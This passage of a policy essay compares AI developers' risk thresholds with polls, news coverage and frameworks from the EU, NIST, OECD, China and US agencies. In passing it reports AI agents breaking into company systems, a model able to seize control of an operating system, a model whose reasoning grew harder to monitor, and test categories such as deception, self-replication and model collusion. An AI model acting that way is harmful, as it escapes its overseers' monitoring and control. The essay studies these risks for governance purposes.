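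Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels affect what people think of a chatbot more than they affect its influence. The contrast is less sharp than their title suggests. The strongest label reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 by which it reduced perceived objectivity, though only the second estimate was statistically significant. The data are consistent with no effect on people's belief that they were right, but also with a reduction of up to 0.20, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. There is better evidence that the strongest label did nothing useful for people's willingness to repair the quarrel.

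More detailed warnings can have larger effects. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of using a chatbot for health information. Some cards described the risks in general terms and others applied them to health. Some participants also learned how chatbots work and why that leads to mistakes.

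The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, as a useful warning should, except among those who already knew more about AI. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and then rate its importance, so an ordinary company notice would probably have a weaker effect.

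A warning can also make a problem more noticeable without making people more worried about it. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people used a tool that pointed out risky features of a chatbot's replies as they appeared. All but one said it had made them more aware of possible harms. Thirty-six said it made overconfidence more visible and 31 said the same of possible made-up facts, but only six mentioned privacy. Their measured concern about each risk did not change significantly from the first week to the second. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change.

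These results suggest that a developer's label could change what people notice and how much they trust a model. That might be enough to affect policy, because a legislator who comes to believe that a model is dangerous can vote accordingly. A banner is little help, though, to a user who has to resist a chatbot's flattery in the middle of an argument about their own life.

### What the public worries about

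Trippenbach and colleagues collected polls from 2025 that show strong public concern about risks outside the developers' categories of weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. This suggests that those categories have not set the public's priorities.

| Concern | Share concerned | Who answered | Matching threshold in the three main frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to stir up political chaos | 77% | Americans (Reuters/Ipsos) | Only Google DeepMind's for manipulation |
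| AI putting too many people permanently out of work | 71% | Americans (Reuters/Ipsos) | None |
| AI companions replacing human relationships | About two-thirds | Americans (Reuters/Ipsos) | None |
| AI disrupting relationships | 60% | Adults in five countries (Seismic Foundation) | None |
| AI's effect on jobs | 57% | Adults in five countries (Seismic Foundation) | None |

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. In several polls, around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI, so the public shares some of developers' concerns. Pollsters can leave risks off their lists, just as developers can. None of the questions in the table covers biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the results don't show how much the public worries about either.

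People can also easily say they are concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. When the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank AI among the problems facing the world, they placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many of their worries about AI seem to be extensions of those older problems. These polls also predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem more likely.

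People name more risks when questions are open-ended. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), members of the public described a wide range of dangers in different settings, although earlier research had suggested that most people were aware of only a few. Many wanted users and the public, as well as governments and companies, to help deal with these dangers. The difference from earlier research could reflect growing familiarity with AI, but it is also what we would expect from the fault-tree experiments when people aren't given a list.

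The 2024 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covered the full range of AI risks. Voters rated these risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap in expected damage was especially wide for deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. If anything, then, the public at the time took some of the dangers on the developers' lists more seriously than experts did.

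Voters and experts also grouped the risks differently. Voters who expected AI cyberattacks to be very damaging also tended to expect severe economic damage, including a financial meltdown. Experts were more likely to link authoritarian rule and wars between great powers with other catastrophes. A framework that includes cyberattacks but omits economic damage may therefore separate risks that many voters think of together.

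The experts had all published at leading machine-learning conferences. But only 120 of the 8,000 people invited agreed to take part, and they may have had unusually strong views. Opinions have probably also changed since then, so the survey is best read as a record of opinion in the early years of ChatGPT.

Developers can affect public worries without using their frameworks. Trippenbach and colleagues say that statements by AI company leaders have helped to keep jobs in the news. Particular events also seem to affect these worries. American searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, even after well-publicised warnings about extinction, but rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

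### What the news covers

In the 1970s, researchers asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes, and compared the answers with a year's coverage in two newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates closely followed the coverage, even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. Slovic and colleagues warn that the influence could run either way, since editors also print what readers already care about.

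Slovic and colleagues describe a precedent for developers who warn about their own products. The scientists who pioneered genetic engineering drew attention to its remote dangers, and newspapers at first praised them for it. The debate then became heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and leading researchers soon regretted speaking up. According to Slovic and colleagues, discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. An AI company that publishes a capability threshold for pandemic weapons could unintentionally have the same effect.

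Studies of AI coverage show that reporters and commentators were discussing risk before developers published their first frameworks in 2023. One study of mostly American news from 2010 to 2022 found that 47% of articles about AI explicitly mentioned risks. It sorted these risks into cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance, and biased data. Only the first category closely matches a threshold in the developers' current frameworks.

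Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, review that study and add their own from Sweden. They found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and campaign groups 10, and the other four had authors from both companies and universities. From 2022, the opinion writers put more emphasis on concrete, short-term risks, although warnings about extinction became famous in the same period.

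Three readers divided the Swedish articles among themselves and judged whether each was about short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. The study therefore depends on individual judgement, and it covers articles only up to a month after Anthropic published its first framework, which is too early to show any effect of the developers' thresholds. It suggests that academics led the Swedish debate and that companies played a clearly smaller part. This matters for public opinion because, as Bruinsma and colleagues note, earlier Swedish research found that people came to see an issue as more important after the traditional news media covered it heavily.

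A better test would be to count news stories about persuasion before and after OpenAI dropped it from its framework, and compare the change with that for stories about cyberattacks, which stayed in the framework. Researchers would have to exclude stories about OpenAI's decision itself and account for elections and major hacks, which also affect coverage.

### An experiment on developers' levels

None of these experiments presented officials or the public with a developer's level or capability threshold. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have written many taxonomies of AI risk for specialists and regulators, but that nobody knows whether they are useful to the people who bear the risks. There appears to be no direct test of how developers' levels and thresholds affect what people treat as risk, though one would not be hard to run.

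Researchers could write a one-page description of a fictional model, covering its test results, its safeguards and who can use it. They would give every participant the same page and randomly assign the rating shown with it.

| Group | Rating on the page | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The effect of the facts alone |
| 2 | "Critical", from the company | Whether a rating adds anything to the facts |
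| 3 | "High", from the company | Whether a lower level reassures people |
| 4 | "Critical", from a public institute | Whether it matters who gives the rating |

Participants would then say whether the company should delay the release, and for how long. The page should explain that each rating is based only on the results shown there. Otherwise participants could reasonably take "Critical" as a sign that the company knew something more, and researchers could not separate the effect of the word itself from the effect of that inference.

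A second task could test whether risk categories influence people's priorities. Participants would divide 100 days of inspectors' time among AI risks. One group would get a list based on the developers' thresholds, with everything else under "other". Another would get a list that merged weapons with cyberattack and gave discrimination, privacy, jobs and emotional dependence a line each. A third would write their own list first. If the lists direct people's attention, a kind of risk should get more days when it has more headings, but if people judge the hazards themselves, its total should be about the same whichever list they see.

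Sample size would be the main difficulty. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, researchers need about 700 people in each group, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. Recruiting that many legislators' staff would be nearly impossible, though it is easy with the public. With 100 officials in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Each official could rate several fictional models to make the estimates more precise.

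Many of the officials would already have read the real frameworks, so researchers should ask about this at the end and separately analyse those who had not. State legislatures that have not yet debated AI safety would be a good place to find such officials.

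## Scales and taxonomies written by other institutions

Governments, international bodies and nonprofits, most of which don't sell AI models, have written their own scales and lists for AI. If they regularly arrive at the developers' categories without the developers' help, that supports the explanation that a common cause led both groups to the same categories.

### Sorting AI by what people do with it

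The original tiers of the EU's AI Act depend on how people use a system. The act bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. It classes others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or rates people's creditworthiness. Companies that sell high-risk software must manage its risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee it. A lower tier requires only disclosure, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. The act adds no new duties for most other software.

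The European Commission proposed these tiers in April 2021, more than two years before developers published their first frameworks, so those frameworks cannot have shaped them. An ethics commission appointed by the German government had recommended a five-level risk pyramid in 2019. Companies had some part in preparing the proposal, since employees of Google and IBM sat on an expert group that advised the European Commission.

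None of the 2021 tiers covered AI that helps someone make a pathogen or that escapes human control. The EU added its duties for general-purpose models during the later negotiations. The omission counts somewhat against the common-cause explanation, because officials who thought hard about AI risk before the developers' frameworks existed chose such different categories. But the chatbots of 2021 could not have given anyone much help with a pathogen, and the Commission was writing a law about product safety and fundamental rights that excluded military uses.

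NIST, the US standards agency, starts from harms instead of uses. Its *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks and just over 200 voluntary actions organisations can take to address them. The list of risks includes CBRN weapons as well as invented facts, loss of privacy, bias, environmental damage, copyright violations and people trusting a system too much.

NIST wrote the profile with advice from a public working group of more than 2,500 members, which companies could join. The profile cites the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which also had 12 headings, including weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, disinformation, invented facts and overreliance. The matching number is probably a coincidence, but NIST's staff had certainly seen a developer's list. That list was much broader than the one in OpenAI's later safety framework, so OpenAI may have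 influenced officials through a product document and had little effect on them through its thresholds.

### Comparing AI with human skills

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. Its centre for research on education developed them to help work out what people will still need to learn. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory, vision, object handling, and robotics. Each has five levels. The OECD calls the set a beta version because researchers do not yet agree on it.

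Academics wrote most of the scales, and none of them measures danger. A model's language level, for example, does not depend on whether it can explain how to make a nerve agent. The scales therefore cannot show whether outsiders would choose the same risk categories as developers, but they can be compared with developers' scales of general ability.

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the language scale. They considered six criteria: how well a system interprets meaning, whether it works with both speech and text, how many languages it handles, and how well it finds knowledge, reasons and learns. They placed the models behind ChatGPT at roughly level 3, although the scale lists dialogue, which ChatGPT was built for, as a typical level 4 task. They marked the models down for weak reasoning and for not learning continuously, so the models' level depends on how one weights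 the six criteria.

The problem-solving scale has the same difficulty. Some AI agents reach level 3 for how they communicate but only level 1 for the kinds of problems they can handle, so an average of 2 would describe neither ability.

Like the OECD's scale, Google DeepMind's 2023 scale has five levels and compares AI with people, but it put that year's ChatGPT at Level 1. The two ratings do not conflict, because DeepMind's levels cover a wide range of cognitive tasks, while the OECD's level 3 describes specific language abilities. A newspaper reader told that a model had reached "Level 3" would learn very little without knowing which scale was used.

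The OECD's ratings have quickly become outdated. Its language experts listed a "lack of advanced reasoning capabilities" among the obstacles holding AI back. By August 2026, OpenAI's Astra could combine several flaws to take control of an operating system. An expert panel that meets every year or two will probably always describe models that people have stopped using.

### One chatbot, three answers

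Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a leading model to answer customers' questions. The bank later lets the chatbot decide who gets a loan, and then moves it to a more capable model.

| Scheme | The chatbot answers questions | It also decides who gets a loan | It moves to a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's tiers | Customers must know it is AI | High-risk | No change of tier |
| NIST's profile | Main concerns are invented facts, privacy and overreliance | Bias becomes a main concern | Same risks, though their size may change |
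| OECD's indicators | About level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction, on the 2025 ratings | No change of level | Levels may rise |

The chatbot's legal position under the AI Act changes only when the bank hands over its lending decisions, and its OECD level changes only with the new model. Like the OECD's scales, the developers' frameworks rate a model regardless of who uses it, so OpenAI's rating for Astra is the same for a bank as for a hacker. A regulator who adopted only the developers' thresholds would have no reason to examine the bank when it handed over its lending decisions.

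### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI ability in a natural unit, time. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only three minutes to finish a task that takes a programmer an hour.

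METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the successes and failures. In a simplified version, if the horizon is *h* and a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a 60-minute horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In March 2025, METR measured similar figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and calculated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

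METR measures a model's time horizon in hours of human work. The unit is easy to understand, which is probably why forecasters and journalists use it so much. But the measurement gets less precise as models improve, because METR has few tasks that take a person several days. In February 2026 it first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. If a law had set stricter rules for models with horizons above 24 hours, regulators could not have said with any confidence whether those rules covered that model.

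METR's time horizon measure does not include a level above which a model counts as dangerous, and METR has not adopted one. The measure is also weak evidence about whether outsiders think like developers, because METR helped invent capability thresholds and depends on developers for early access to their models.

### Lists of the gravest dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to the developers' subject. More than 100 experts wrote it, again under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They sorted the risks into three groups:

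- malicious use, which covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control
- effects on society, which cover jobs and people's ability to think and choose for themselves

The 2025 edition also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped them when it narrowed its scope to newly emerging risks from the most capable models. Two of the eight remaining subjects, jobs and human autonomy, have no counterpart among the developers' main thresholds. The other six overlap heavily with those thresholds.

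The report is only partly independent of the companies. Academics led the writing, but developers' staff reviewed drafts, and some of the evidence came from the frameworks. To show that AI might help novices make weapons, the report cites several companies' decisions to add safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that possibility. Cautious decisions that companies made under their own thresholds thus became evidence of the hazard in a report to governments. That is reasonable, since the companies had run the tests, but a reader who treats the report and the frameworks as independent evidence counts the same tests twice.

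In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee for cybersecurity published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covers dozens of risks, from biased data to AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. Its passage on weapons draws on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so it is not an independent judgement. The official English version warns that AI could make it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Biden's order also refers to "non-experts" and uses the same four verbs in the same sequence. Both texts then cover the automated discovery of software flaws and attacks on "a wide range of potential targets".

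The Chinese drafters almost certainly consulted the American order, which had probably taken some of its wording from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that developers' staff helped to write. The phrase therefore seems to have passed from the paper to the Chinese drafters through the order. They extended it to missiles, which China's export controls group with the other three kinds of weapon, and added concerns of their own around it, such as "cognitive warfare". Version 2.0, which Chinese research institutes and companies helped to write in 2025, added people's dependence on humanlike chatbots, a risk for which none of the three main Western frameworks has a threshold.

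Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a more technical framework in July 2025. It puts a model in a green, yellow or red zone for each danger. Crossing the yellow line is a warning, and crossing the red one means the risk is intolerable. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve much the same purpose as the yellow line.

The laboratory tested recent models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack, though later models surely have.

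The seven areas in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework are close to a full list of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind track or study. But the laboratory also trains large models, so its framework is another developer's scheme, and it appeared more than a year after the Western ones. The finding on persuasion is more informative than this overlap, because the laboratory tested for persuasion three months after OpenAI dropped the category and found most models past the warning line.

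### A threshold set by the National Security Agency

In June 2026 the US government began developing its own measure, a classified test of hacking ability that helps determine which models are "covered frontier models". A White House order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop the test and set the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model is covered. Developers have no formal say in that decision, though the order told the agencies to work with them to design the related voluntary arrangements.

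*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House postponed a ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. As with California's SB 53, concerns about competitiveness affected companies' duties more than which dangers were covered.

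The agencies finished the framework quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that it was final, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), officials planned to discuss it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposed tiers into law, but governments can evidently act faster, at least when a measure is voluntary and needs no vote.

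CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its framework for testing AI models but still not released it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted in August that many details were confidential. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) describes a letter in which advocacy groups argued that the government had a duty to publish the "parameters" of its reviews. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain the framework.

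Test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train a model on published ones, as OpenAI worried had happened with ExploitBench, and criminals could learn from them. But the agency could keep the questions secret and still publish what the tests cover and where the threshold lies. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is stricter than OpenAI's "Critical" level, looser, or about the same. Of the schemes in this group, this one has the most independent author and is the hardest to compare with the developers' schemes.

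### Federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a much larger role for the government. It objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards at each level. They would have six months to publish the scale, after testing the levels against real incidents.

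Federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models and buildings. They would look only at national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious ones.

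The document names no author or issuing organisation, so readers cannot check who paid for it or whether developers contributed to it. It is hostile to self-regulation and promises a system in which "the government defines the hazard". Yet the hazards it lists are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which also appear in all ten of the laws, papers and commitments published between 2023 and 2026. It also uses the developers' basic design, in which each level requires its own safeguards.

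These may simply be the worst hazards, or, after three years of documents built around the same list, anyone writing about AI and national security may start with it. The proposal is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that people can reject a developer's authority and still use its categories.

The scale is modeled on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The nuclear categories work well partly because they start from a quantity that inspectors can weigh. Under the department's 1992 standard, a building that held at least 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 fell into the lowest hazard category, and one that held 900 grams fell into the next. AI has no comparable unit, and METR's attempt to measure ability in hours shows how quickly a promising one can stop being useful. The agencies would therefore have to interpret the same vague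 phrases that trouble the companies, such as "significantly helps a novice". They might still apply them more consistently, because one body would judge every company's models and would lose no sales by giving a high rating.

Other proposals differ more over who should decide than over what is dangerous. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. Their letter dealt mostly with catastrophic risks and loss of control, and mentioned the safety of children's chatbots as a further measure. In 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King had proposed federal oversight for only four threats: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). They left out loss of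 control, which had become hard to omit by 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles are broader, covering "other AI harms" as well as catastrophes (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Classifying the companies' decisions

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes classifying the judgements companies make in reaching those claims, while leaving the list of dangers unchanged. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and request corrections. Martino Lena objects that the Commission still has to work with definitions the companies wrote, and that many of the companies' choices look like technical necessities but are decisions about values.

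In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which does not reveal whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. A model that completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% under this rule, 40% if refusals count as failures, and about 57% if they are excluded. If the threshold were 60%, only OpenAI's rule would put the model over it. OpenAI chose the most cautious of these rules, but another company could choose a different one and publish a lower score for an equally capable model.

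Her second example is harder to settle with a calculation. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Better science might let researchers measure that loss more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

Under her proposal, the EU's AI Office would maintain a public list of the points where such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would report what they chose at each point and why. The AI Office could then compare the reports and see, for instance, that one company always resolved doubts in favour of release. She does not want the office to prescribe the right choice, because she thinks the technology moves too fast for fixed safety standards.

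This would fix one weakness of delegation, since regulators could at least make like-for-like comparisons. It would also take little work to start, because her examples all come from public documents. But companies could learn to fill in the list with harmless standard phrases, much as law schools learned to manage the figures behind their rankings. Even when the office can see a bad choice, it may find it hard to challenge without a standard to judge it by.

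### Starting from people who have been harmed

Most of these schemes come from experts who asked what could go wrong, but a few researchers have started from what people say has already happened to them. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues tested their categories on a public collection of incidents and tried to keep the language simple enough for anyone to use. Their main headings describe what a person loses, such as autonomy, reputation, money, mental health or civil rights. Cyberattack is not a main heading because, for the victim, it is a way of losing money or privacy.

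For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities talked to a chatbot and discussed its answers. The answers were seldom openly abusive, but participants objected to subtler problems, such as portrayals of disabled people as sad or inspiring. A test for offensive words would have missed most of these problems. Several of the researchers worked for Google, so even a list of harms that begins with the people affected can be partly a developer's work.

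Lists based on people's experience are a good guide to common harms but a poor one to unprecedented harms. No focus group could report surviving a pandemic that AI helped to start, for example, because none has happened yet. The developers' frameworks deal almost entirely with unprecedented harms.

### Where the lists agree

| Scheme | Main author | Developers' part | Dangers shared with the three main frameworks |
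|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's tiers, as proposed in 2021 | European Commission | Staff on an earlier advisory group | None |
| NIST's profile, 2024 | US standards agency | Open working group; OpenAI document among the references | Weapons, cybersecurity |
| OECD's indicators, 2025 | Mostly academics | Their products are among the systems rated | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | More than 100 experts | Reviewed drafts and supplied evidence | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control |
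| China's framework, 2024 and 2025 | National standards committee | Companies helped with version 2.0 | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
| Shanghai and Concordia framework, 2025 | A developer and a safety organisation | Co-author | Nearly all |
| Classified cyber tests, 2026 | US security agencies | Consulted on the voluntary arrangements | Cyberattack |
| Federal hazard levels, proposed 2026 | Not named | Unknown | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |

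An institution's purpose is a better predictor of the risks it lists than its closeness to the developers. Institutions that set out to prevent catastrophes or protect national security, even those most hostile to the industry, list nearly all the same risks as the developers, while institutions that set out to protect schools, jobs or rights list almost none of them. This supports a narrower form of the common-cause explanation, that people who have decided to consider only catastrophes tend to choose the same ones. It doesn't explain why so many officials decided to consider only catastrophes.

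The most useful comparison would be with a list of grave dangers that predates the frameworks, such as the one published in March 2021 by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress. It named five threats: information operations, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and biotechnology, including the possibility that AI could help to engineer a deadlier pathogen. Cyberattack and engineered disease were therefore on an official American list two and a half years before Anthropic's first policy. The list did not include AI that escapes human control or AI that speeds up AI research.

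This is good evidence that the first two categories could reach the government without the frameworks, but weaker evidence that they could do so without the companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. One of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

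### Access to the models

Independent authors often cannot test models themselves, which gives them a practical reason to rely on developers' categories. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and the second is the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models. The two are connected because officials who cannot examine a model have to define its risks from what its developer has published.

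Britain's AI Security Institute is among the world's most experienced public testers, but it still depends on developers' goodwill for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave it no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, then promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar demand of the American order, arguing that the public should not have to accept AI's most consequential results on "institutional faith".

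Giving outside evaluators access would not by itself make a scheme independent. METR has studied Anthropic from inside the company, but its evaluators still considered whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had written. Outsiders with their own tests could notice a danger that no developer has a category for, but they currently seldom get to examine models before release.
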